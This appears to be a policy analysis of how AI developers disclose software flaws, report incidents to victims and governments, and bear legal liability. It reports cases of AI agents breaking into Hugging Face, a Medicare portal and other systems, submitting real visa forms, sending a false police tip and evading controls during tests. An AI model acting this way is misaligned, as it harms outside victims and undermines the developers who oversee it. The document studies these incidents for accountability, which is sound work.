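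Even good reports can overwhelm maintainers if there are too many. In March 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, paused its scheme for internet software because flaws were being found faster than maintainers could fix them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects Project Zero's new deadlines to make this worse, and predicts in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

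OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits for its Daybreak security programme and pays security researchers to work with maintainers. Anthropic has given money to open-source security organisations and offers eligible maintainers free scans and six months of its Claude Ultra subscription. Anthropic intends the scans for teams that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws, so they are least suitable for the most overloaded projects.

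Credits cost the companies less than their face value, and they don't pay anyone's wages. They can save a maintainer time if they are used to write and test repairs, but using them for more scanning lengthens the queue of flaws to fix.

OpenAI's work on PHP, a language that runs many websites, is a better example because the help went to the people doing the repair. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers led the repair over two months, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others provided research, technical support and coordination, and prepared protections before the flaw became public. This is OpenAI's account of its own project, and few flaws would justify so much effort.

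Developers could reply that they only have a duty to report the flaws, because they didn't write the code, nobody expects independent researchers to repair the flaws they report, and attackers would have found the same flaws anyway. A duty to help fix them might even discourage developers from looking for flaws.

There is some evidence that others find the same flaws, since the security company Wiz discovered the PHP flaws independently. This is a strong argument for looking for flaws and telling maintainers soon, but a weaker one for publishing unrepaired flaws in bulk. Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. They can't see every attack, but the figure suggests that attackers would never have used most of these flaws. Publishing the details of 270 that still work would make it easier for attackers to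 choose which to exploit.

The argument also applies to the developer's own delays. If someone else is likely to find a flaw within weeks, a delay in Anthropic's review is dangerous, just as a delay by the maintainer is. A company that gives maintainers 30 days should also set itself a limit for passing on flaws that its reviewers have confirmed.

A developer that sends one well-documented report has probably done enough, but sending hundreds takes up months of other people's time. The developer can usually write and test repairs more easily than volunteers can. It also profits from open-source software, much of which unpaid people maintain, as Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out. It should therefore not set disclosure deadlines for more flaws than a team can repair in time, unless it supplies the repairs or pays for the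 extra hours. If a flaw is already under attack, the developer should give notice immediately, however many reports are waiting.

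## Telling victims, governments and the public about incidents

The owner of a piece of software can often repair a flaw that an AI developer reports before anyone exploits it, but if the developer's own agent has already used the flaw to break in, the owner has an intrusion to deal with and may not know about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government 83 days later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Australians might never have discovered the break-in without the company's email.

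### What each audience needs

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should base reporting rules on the public purposes those rules serve. For incidents involving AI agents, this means treating victims, governments and the public separately, because they need different information at different times.

Developers should tell the victim first. The victim needs to know when the agent got in, which passwords or keys it may have copied, and what it left behind, so that staff can change the credentials and remove any new accounts or files. The developer's transcripts usually contain much of this. The victim's logs show what the agent's commands did, but companies typically keep logs for only 90 days, according to a TechRadar article. If the Australian agency followed that practice, it would have deleted the break-in logs on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's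 email.

A government needs facts it can act on, such as whether the agent is still running, who else it has reached, and whether other public systems have the same flaw. These facts can be incomplete. For example, police searching for a criminal would like to know on the first day that the intrusion came from a laboratory's test, even if nobody can yet explain how the test went wrong.

The public and other laboratories mainly need to know causes and lessons, which take longer to establish. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. A developer that writes one document for everyone will probably make victims wait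 until it can explain the causes.

### How long the notices took

The table gives the main dates in 2026 for six cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When it didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

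| Case | Event | Developer found it | Victim told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July, with the break-in from 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Unclear; the victim had told law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | Two of the three; dates unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
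| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September, after press reports |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, as the victim was a government agency | By 24 September |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Unclear | Unclear, though Anthropic reported it | As for the victim | October |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Early October | As for the victim | October |

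OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it linked the break-in to its own agents. By then Hugging Face had found, contained and announced the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's notice was still useful because it identified the intruder and let the two companies investigate together. But Hugging Face discovered the attack only because it had a capable security team, which many victims lack.

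The delays in the Philadelphia and Medicare cases had different causes. Anthropic didn't notice the false tip for 72 days, then told the police fairly quickly. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in and at least another 29 to report it. A rule requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery would have moved the Medicare notice from 10 September to 15 August at the latest, but the police would hardly have heard any sooner.

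If the deadline starts at discovery, a developer can also benefit from not looking for incidents. Regulators could avoid this by requiring developers to search the records of every test within, say, 30 days and give notice within 72 hours after that. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, would then have heard by 22 July and the Philadelphia police by 20 August. Those dates assume that the search would have found the incident, which isn't certain, since Anthropic's first review in July missed a break-in.

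Nobody knows how complete the public record is. A security executive writing in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably above 80. This is one person's tally, but the labs have kept finding older cases in their own searches. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

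### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4am and 5am on 19 June (18 June in the United States) and retrieved both public and non-public data.

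OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during the review of old runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email reported a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records, and it offered to brief the agency.

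Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

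Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the agency's own procedures added more than a week before senior officials knew. OpenAI made this further delay more likely by emailing an address where strangers report vulnerabilities, because its message looked like an ordinary flaw report. It should have telephoned the agency's security staff and the national cyber authorities, and begun by explaining that its own agent had broken in.

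Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI may have needed some of those 29 days to check whether the agent had seen patients' records. However, Services Australia had its own logs and could have started the same check in August. The agency also had an open flaw on a public website that someone else could have found while OpenAI was investigating.

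According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and give them regular updates. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age reports that the review covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has good reason to be thorough, because its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

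The Australian government set up a taskforce and is considering whether the agent's actions broke Australian law. It is also considering whether to require reports of cyber incidents involving AI, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### What the law requires

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states whose laws on frontier AI include incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to report serious incidents if their general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", the act's term for dangers that could spread widely. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets out how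 a company can comply.

The table applies these rules to the Hugging Face break-in as if all of them had been in force. The break-in happened during testing, killed nobody and did modest damage.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Would it cover Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Arguable, as deception |
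| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | Arguable, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Probably, if it covers the models involved |

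Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in did far less harm than that. That leaves the clause on deception, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause doesn't apply if the developer was running an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

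OpenAI designed its test to produce hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI, so the exception probably wouldn't help the company. A regulator could point to the agents' unauthorised message board and their control of internal systems. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a flaw isn't deception, and that breaking into one company doesn't show that a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths has become more likely. Both positions seem reasonable, so a developer's lawyers could advise it not to report. If the clause applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

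New York's deadline would have been 23 July. The bill its legislature first passed in 2025 suited this case better, because it covered a model acting without a user's request if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The state then rewrote the act to follow California's closely.

The European code comes closest to covering this case because it expressly mentions cyberattacks. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to file its first report by 25 July. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was released in July, while the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. If the exemption covers the research model, the duty to report could depend on which of two models used together caused the damage.

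The Medicare break-in would be even harder to fit into these rules. The agent accessed non-public statistics on one portal and harmed nobody, so none of the laws would clearly have required a report, even though the case mattered to Australia. The state and European laws in the table also require reports to a government office, so a developer could meet every deadline without informing the victim.

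Ordinary cyber law makes the victim responsible for reporting an incident. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), an American rule likely to take effect in early 2027 will require most larger companies in 16 critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Hugging Face might have had to report under such a rule. The rule can't help when the victim has noticed nothing, because the 72 hours start only once the victim believes there has been an incident.

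The White House has demanded more than any of these laws require. In October its new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that a few days later the force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for receiving the reports. It is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would set a firmer deadline of 72 hours, but only for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

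### The federal reporting practices

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that don't have these laws' gaps. Under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), an event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the laboratory. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would both count, whatever the damage.

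The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target. In the Hugging Face case, this would include the customer of the cloud company Modal whose unsecured application the agents used as a base for the main attack. Developers should also give victims' security staff timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the other companies involved in building and testing models.

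Developers should give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, but a victim that sees an AI agent on its servers usually can't tell whose it is. Through such channels, Hugging Face would have had to ask every laboratory in turn on 16 July. A single government office that could forward a victim's technical evidence to every laboratory would be more useful, and it could require each to search its records and reply.

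After meeting any legal duties, developers should voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to specialist offices at NIST and the NSA. The National Law Review adds that these reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which systems it compromised. The agencies also want developers to inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". This wording lets a developer decide that a long investigation must come first.

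Near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents. Hoefer argues that they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. OpenAI's experience supports him. Its agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May and June, weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had shared a short account of this in June, Anthropic might have searched its own records a month earlier, and AISI might have reconsidered giving its agents internet access.

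If every laboratory reported every odd action separately, the government would face a backlog like that of maintainers who receive hundreds of flaw reports. A sensible rule could require developers to file an individual report within 72 hours whenever an agent enters or deceives an outside organisation without instruction, however small the damage. They could report near misses in a monthly batch, unless one revealed a flaw that other laboratories needed to fix at once.

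### Reasons to wait

Kwon's reason for waiting, that OpenAI wanted more facts, has some force for publication, because early accounts are often wrong. The Record noted that OpenAI and Hugging Face at first gave materially different accounts of how the agents got in, and that OpenAI didn't explain what data its agents had accessed or for how long. A week later, Hugging Face had to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A mistake like that can hurt a company's business. OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked also changed after a closer investigation.

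These errors seem tolerable given the benefits of publishing early. OpenAI labelled its first statement preliminary and said it was publishing early to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Both companies then corrected and extended their accounts. Notifying the victim carries even less risk, since the victim can check the notice against its own records.

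Attackers can also learn a method from a detailed account. This is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw until it is fixed, but not to hide the incident. OpenAI waited until 28 July, a week after its first announcement, to name the software through which its agents had reached the internet. By then it had reported the flaw to the supplier, JFrog, which confirmed that there was a fix. Developers can tell victims privately long before they publish such details.

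### Whether openness leads to lawsuits

Companies may be more worried about being sued. A candid report explains what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this helps anyone trying to prevent another incident, but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Frances Green, writing in the National Law Review, advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can claim legal privilege over the results. That protects the company but may also keep the most useful findings from other laboratories.

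*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that openness lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. (One author works at Hugging Face, though the paper was written before the break-in.) American courts ask whether a company took reasonable precautions, not just whether it did what its competitors do. In a 1932 case, a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

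Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards such as NIST's can already carry legal weight, and that a developer with thorough records can show it met them. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. They also point to aviation, where strict documentation rules have made liability more predictable without stopping innovation.

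Most of this evidence concerns records that a company keeps before an accident, so it is much weaker evidence that publishing a frank account afterwards will help. If an agent escapes through a flaw that nobody could have known about, and the developer had live monitoring and stopped the test at once, an open account may well persuade a court that the developer was careful. But someone suing OpenAI for negligence would want to quote its account, which included the June alert that its staff didn't act on and the concession that it "should" have responded earlier.

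The lawsuits against OpenAI that followed show that a company can be open about an incident and still be sued. Kierans and colleagues claim only that openness reduces the exposure of responsible developers, so the lawsuits don't refute them. Filing a suit is also much easier than winning one. A fairer test would compare how courts and insurers treat OpenAI with how they treat a developer that concealed a similar incident, but that comparison may not be possible for years.

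Even if the argument is right, it gives careless developers little reason to be open, because they have the most to lose from the candid accounts that would teach outsiders the most. If careful companies always published their incidents, silence might look suspicious, but only to people who knew that something had happened. Services Australia didn't know, so its protection depended on whether OpenAI was willing to write to it.

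Developers should have to disclose incidents to victims and governments, but their analysis of the causes should have some protection from use as evidence in lawsuits. American law already bars people who sue over a plane crash from using the official accident report as evidence, although they can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI incidents could cover a developer's explanation of what it should have done differently, but it shouldn't cover the dates, logs and transcripts that victims need to secure their systems and recover their losses.

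## Paying for harm under liability law

Even if a company knows which laboratory's model broke into its systems, it has to pay for the clean-up unless the law makes someone else pay. In the United States, most of the relevant rules come from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges in each state have developed case by case. Van der Merwe and colleagues surveyed this law in 2024 and found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models. The lawsuits that followed the incidents of 2026 are still at an early stage.

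Two hypothetical cases show how much liability depends on the legal doctrine. In the test case, an AI lab's agent leaves a hacking exercise and breaks into a hospital's network. In the misuse case, a thief with an ordinary account uses a released model to help him break into the same hospital's network. Each break-in costs the hospital $10m.

| Doctrine | What the hospital must prove | Main obstacle in the test case | Main obstacle in the misuse case |
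|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | The developer holds the evidence | The thief's crime came in between |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong while doing the employer's work | Software isn't an employee | Neither is the thief |
| Product liability | A product was defective when sold, and the defect caused injury or damage | The developer hasn't sold the model | Courts may not treat a model as a product |
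| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon and highly dangerous even when everyone is careful | The loss usually has to be physical | The model is in a customer's hands |
| Public nuisance | The developer unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares | The hospital needs a special injury of its own | The developer doesn't control the thief |
| Computer-crime law | Someone intentionally entered a computer without permission | Nobody at the laboratory intended it | The thief did, but may have no money |

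### Negligence

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, so the hospital can sue a developer it has never dealt with. Courts judge care partly by weighing the burden of precautions against the risk of harm, as in the Hand formula, and partly by outside standards. Those standards may come to include the federal practices of October 2026. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, ignoring an industry's safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, and breaking a safety law can be conclusive. Obeying the law usually isn't a complete defence, because a court can find that a careful company would have done more.

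In the test case, the hospital struggles to find out what the laboratory did. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubted that even Hugging Face could easily prove negligence. He thought its best argument was that OpenAI had been unreasonable to relax the models' safeguards, but the company had good reasons to test a less constrained model. Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed that its staff had let the test continue after an alert in June. A claimant can now challenge that decision, which a jury can judge more easily than the design of a safeguard.

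If a developer is less open, victims might not know whom to sue. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of free software, to stop accepting new accounts. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later traced the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI has said it is investigating.

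Negligence law also protects people better against injury and property damage than against financial loss. Many American courts refuse to award damages for purely financial losses to people who had no prior dealings with the defendant, with exceptions that vary by state. The hospital would have a good claim for a ruined scanner, and an injured patient would have a better one. Lost income and the cost of investigating a data theft would be harder to recover.

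### When a customer's crime breaks the chain

In the misuse case, the hospital must also link the developer to a crime that someone else chose to commit. Courts were once more willing to hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but they have long made exceptions. In *Stansbie v Troman*, a 1948 English case, a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The court made the decorator pay because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

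Modern American courts mostly ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A filter against hacking resembles the lock because it is meant to stop the crime that occurred. Developers have also warned about this crime for years. If the thief had instead used the model to polish a job application, gotten a job at the hospital and stolen drugs, a court would almost certainly find the chain of causation broken.

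Foreseeability doesn't always determine liability. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about AI in the same way.

The hospital must also prove that the break-in wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness. If the thief could have got the same help from an open-weight model, the developer can argue that better filters wouldn't have prevented the break-in.

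The first rulings may come from lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument against another defence, that the First Amendment protects the company. On 25 November, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Even if OpenAI wins, its argument about factual information would apply less well to an agent that carries out a break-in, because such an agent does more than provide information.

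### Employees and products

If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have had to pay for the harm, however carefully it had hired and trained the engineer. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". It doesn't apply to an AI agent because the law doesn't treat software as a person with duties, so the company has no employee's wrong to answer for. Companies can't simply blame the software either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes, but it held the airline liable for the airline's own lack of care.

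Legislators could extend the rule to AI. Weil compares the result to a nightclub's liability for its bouncer. The club pays if he breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The Hugging Face agents were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had set as their goal, so OpenAI would probably have to pay. It might not have to pay for harm caused by a model pursuing a goal of its own that it had acquired in training. This is a serious weakness, because the developer would then escape liability for the kind of misalignment that most worries safety researchers.

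Product liability looks more promising for the misuse case. A bystander can sue the maker of a defective product, and in many states can show a defect by identifying a safer, reasonable alternative design. The hospital might point to a filter that a rival developer already uses. But it must first persuade the court that a model is a product, and American courts have usually said that software isn't one unless it is part of a physical object. OpenAI makes this argument in the Florida shooting cases. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, insofar as they concerned its app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

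Product liability fits the test case badly because the laboratory hasn't supplied the model to anyone. The most dangerous version of a model therefore falls largely outside the doctrine lawmakers most often propose for AI.

### Reservoirs, explosives and models

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. One source of the idea is *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. A Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and didn't seal them properly, and the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands hadn't been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. The Lords limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

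The rule in Rylands v Fletcher, which made a mill owner liable for water that escaped from his reservoir, would not cover most break-ins by an AI agent that leaves its test environment, although the two escapes seem similar. English judges have since limited the rule to exceptionally dangerous things and to harm to a neighbour's interest in land. A stranger's malicious act can also be a defence, so the rule would hardly help when someone misuses a model.

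American courts developed a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. Under a widely cited modern version, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "a matter of common usage". Few people use dynamite, but most adults drive, so ordinary negligence rules apply to driving even though it kills many people.

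Whether AI counts as common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. Millions of people use AI agents, but only a handful of organisations run new models through hacking tests with the safeguards off, which is a good reason to treat testing separately from misuse. Courts also typically refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects after selling them. That exception fits a hosted model less clearly, since the model still runs on the developer's computers while the thief uses it.

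The requirement that reasonable care could not eliminate the danger may be the hardest to meet. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical spill from a railway tank car because ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. A developer could make the same argument about the tests in which someone left an internet connection open, but would have more trouble applying it to agents that got out through a flaw nobody knew about.

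### Public nuisance and computer crime

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road. Governments usually bring these claims and ask a court to order the defendant to stop or to clean up. The hospital could sue only if its harm differed from everyone else's, which it could probably show if an agent had broken into its systems.

Courts disagree about whether companies create a nuisance by selling products that other people then use. A California appeals court held paint makers liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous, while Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to hold Johnson & Johnson liable for its opioid sales. Part of this dispute doesn't arise when a developer runs its own tests, because the developer controls the activity throughout.

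The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and it lets some victims sue for their losses. It clearly covers the thief in the misuse case. In the test case, the evaluators intended the agent to attack a mock server, not the hospital, and the agent isn't a person whose intentions count. Carelessness alone isn't enough to break this law, but a prosecutor would have a better argument if the evaluators realised the agent was inside a real hospital's systems and let it continue.

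### Weil's and Porcaro's arguments for strict liability

Weil argues that negligence law requires victims to establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model. Even developers don't know this, since they can't verify that a model will do what they intend. Victims must then prove that the developer fell short, using evidence that the developer holds. Strict liability avoids both problems and leaves the developer to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

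To use invented figures, suppose a hacking programme has a 1% chance each year of causing outsiders $200m of harm, an expected loss of $2m. Better monitoring would cost $0.6m a year and halve the risk, preventing $1m of expected harm, so the developer should buy it. If victims had to prove that going without the better monitoring was careless, and could do so only a quarter of the time, a developer without it would expect to pay $0.5m a year in damages, less than the monitoring costs. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, so the monitoring would save $1m a year in expected damages and the developer would have a reason to buy it.

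Weil used the Hugging Face attack as evidence that substantial danger remains even after reasonable precautions. OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and had isolated the test, and he considered neither measure obviously careless. OpenAI's August disclosure makes the attack a weaker example, since stopping after the June alert was an obvious precaution. His point about evidence holds up better, because outsiders learned of that alert only from OpenAI.

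Porcaro reaches a similar conclusion from the developers' own descriptions of their technology. He reasons that if models are increasingly good at hacking and no safeguard is perfect, some danger to digital infrastructure is unavoidable, just as some danger is unavoidable with dynamite or nuclear waste. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciphering the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done. He admits that the requirement of physical harm is an obstacle, but thinks courts might stretch the doctrine, especially when a cyberattack also causes physical damage. State legislatures could change the rule without waiting for Congress.

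The two proposals differ most on misuse. Porcaro's joint liability would usually leave the host to pay everything, because the thief will rarely be able to pay. Weil supports bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make the developer strictly liable only if the system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended it or was negligent. To recover from the developer under these bills, a hospital robbed by a criminal would still have to prove negligence by the developer.

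Weil's version seems better for a general-purpose model. If a careful host had to pay for every crime its customers commit, that would push it to refuse a lot of legitimate security work, which already happens too often. Strict liability has fewer drawbacks for a test that the developer runs, because there is no customer to blame and no defender whose request the developer might refuse.

### What strict liability could discourage

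Developers could reasonably object that strict liability would expose them to enormous claims for accidents they couldn't have prevented. The same agent might enter one company's server or 10,000, depending mostly on what it found online. Judges sometimes limit "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability for this reason, but a developer can't know in advance whether a judge will.

Strict liability could also discourage useful research. A hacking test may help thousands of defenders who pay the developer nothing, while the developer would pay for everyone the test hurt, so it might run fewer tests than society would want. If strict liability covered only tests, a developer could reduce its liability by testing less and releasing a model it didn't understand. A law should therefore also make the developer liable for what an agent does without instructions after release, as the bills that Weil supports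 would. Governments could pay for tests that mainly benefit the public.

Open-weight developers face the most pressure, because they may earn nothing from the copies others run. Porcaro's rule would put much of this burden on whoever hosts the copy. Under the bills that Weil supports, a criminal who retrained the model to attack a hospital would be responsible instead of the developer. But if a careful user ran an unmodified copy and the model attacked someone on its own, the developer would have to pay even though it could not have intervened. A university might reasonably stop publishing models under such a rule, which would also hurt defenders who depend on open models.

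A court could require the developer to produce its logs and presume negligence if the developer refused. This would make negligence easier to prove without making careful developers pay for harm. But it wouldn't help if the logs were complete and nobody could say what a careful developer would have done.

### Capped liability and insurance

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Weil would require developers to carry insurance for harms that insurers can cover, so that victims could collect even if the company couldn't pay. The requirement would start when a developer uses a model internally, and perhaps earlier.

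One proposal for harms too large to insure is for courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases, in proportion to the larger danger the conduct created. Suppose a careless test has a 1% chance of causing a $10m break-in and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $100bn disaster. The disaster adds $1m of expected harm, so to make the developer take it into account, a court would have to add $100m in damages whenever the break-in occurred. But no jury can estimate a 1-in-100,000 chance with much confidence. American courts also usually require something worse than carelessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional.

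Another model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. Operators can't use most of the usual legal defences after a serious accident, but the law caps their total liability at roughly $16bn. In 2024 Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, proposed similar strict but limited liability for AI catastrophes. Victims would get money without having to prove fault, and developers would know the most they could owe.

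The right cap on liability depends on how much the company is worth. Suppose the law capped liability at $5bn and required insurance for the whole amount. A laboratory worth $1bn would pay more than before, because its insurer would charge for harm that the laboratory could never have paid for itself. A laboratory worth $500bn would pay less, because it would no longer be liable for harm above $5bn, even though it could pay a hundred times that amount. A fairer law would set the cap at no less than the company's own worth and use insurance to protect victims of smaller companies.

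Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose that a developer's tests cause $20m of expected insured losses a year, and that monitoring costing $3m would cut this to $12m. If the premium is based on expected losses, the developer can spend $3m on monitoring and save up to $8m in premiums. But monitoring won't lower its premium if every developer pays the same amount, so it has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

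Nineteenth-century boiler insurers inspected the boilers they covered and could refuse to insure dangerous ones. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires for years, and many became stricter about basic security only after ransomware losses rose around 2020. An AI insurer would need access to test logs, staff who could judge them, and a right to stop covering tests that failed inspection. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which makes the risk much harder to spread than the risk of house fires.

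### People v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it is attached to, in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable" environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies, and misled the public by claiming to test models under strict control.

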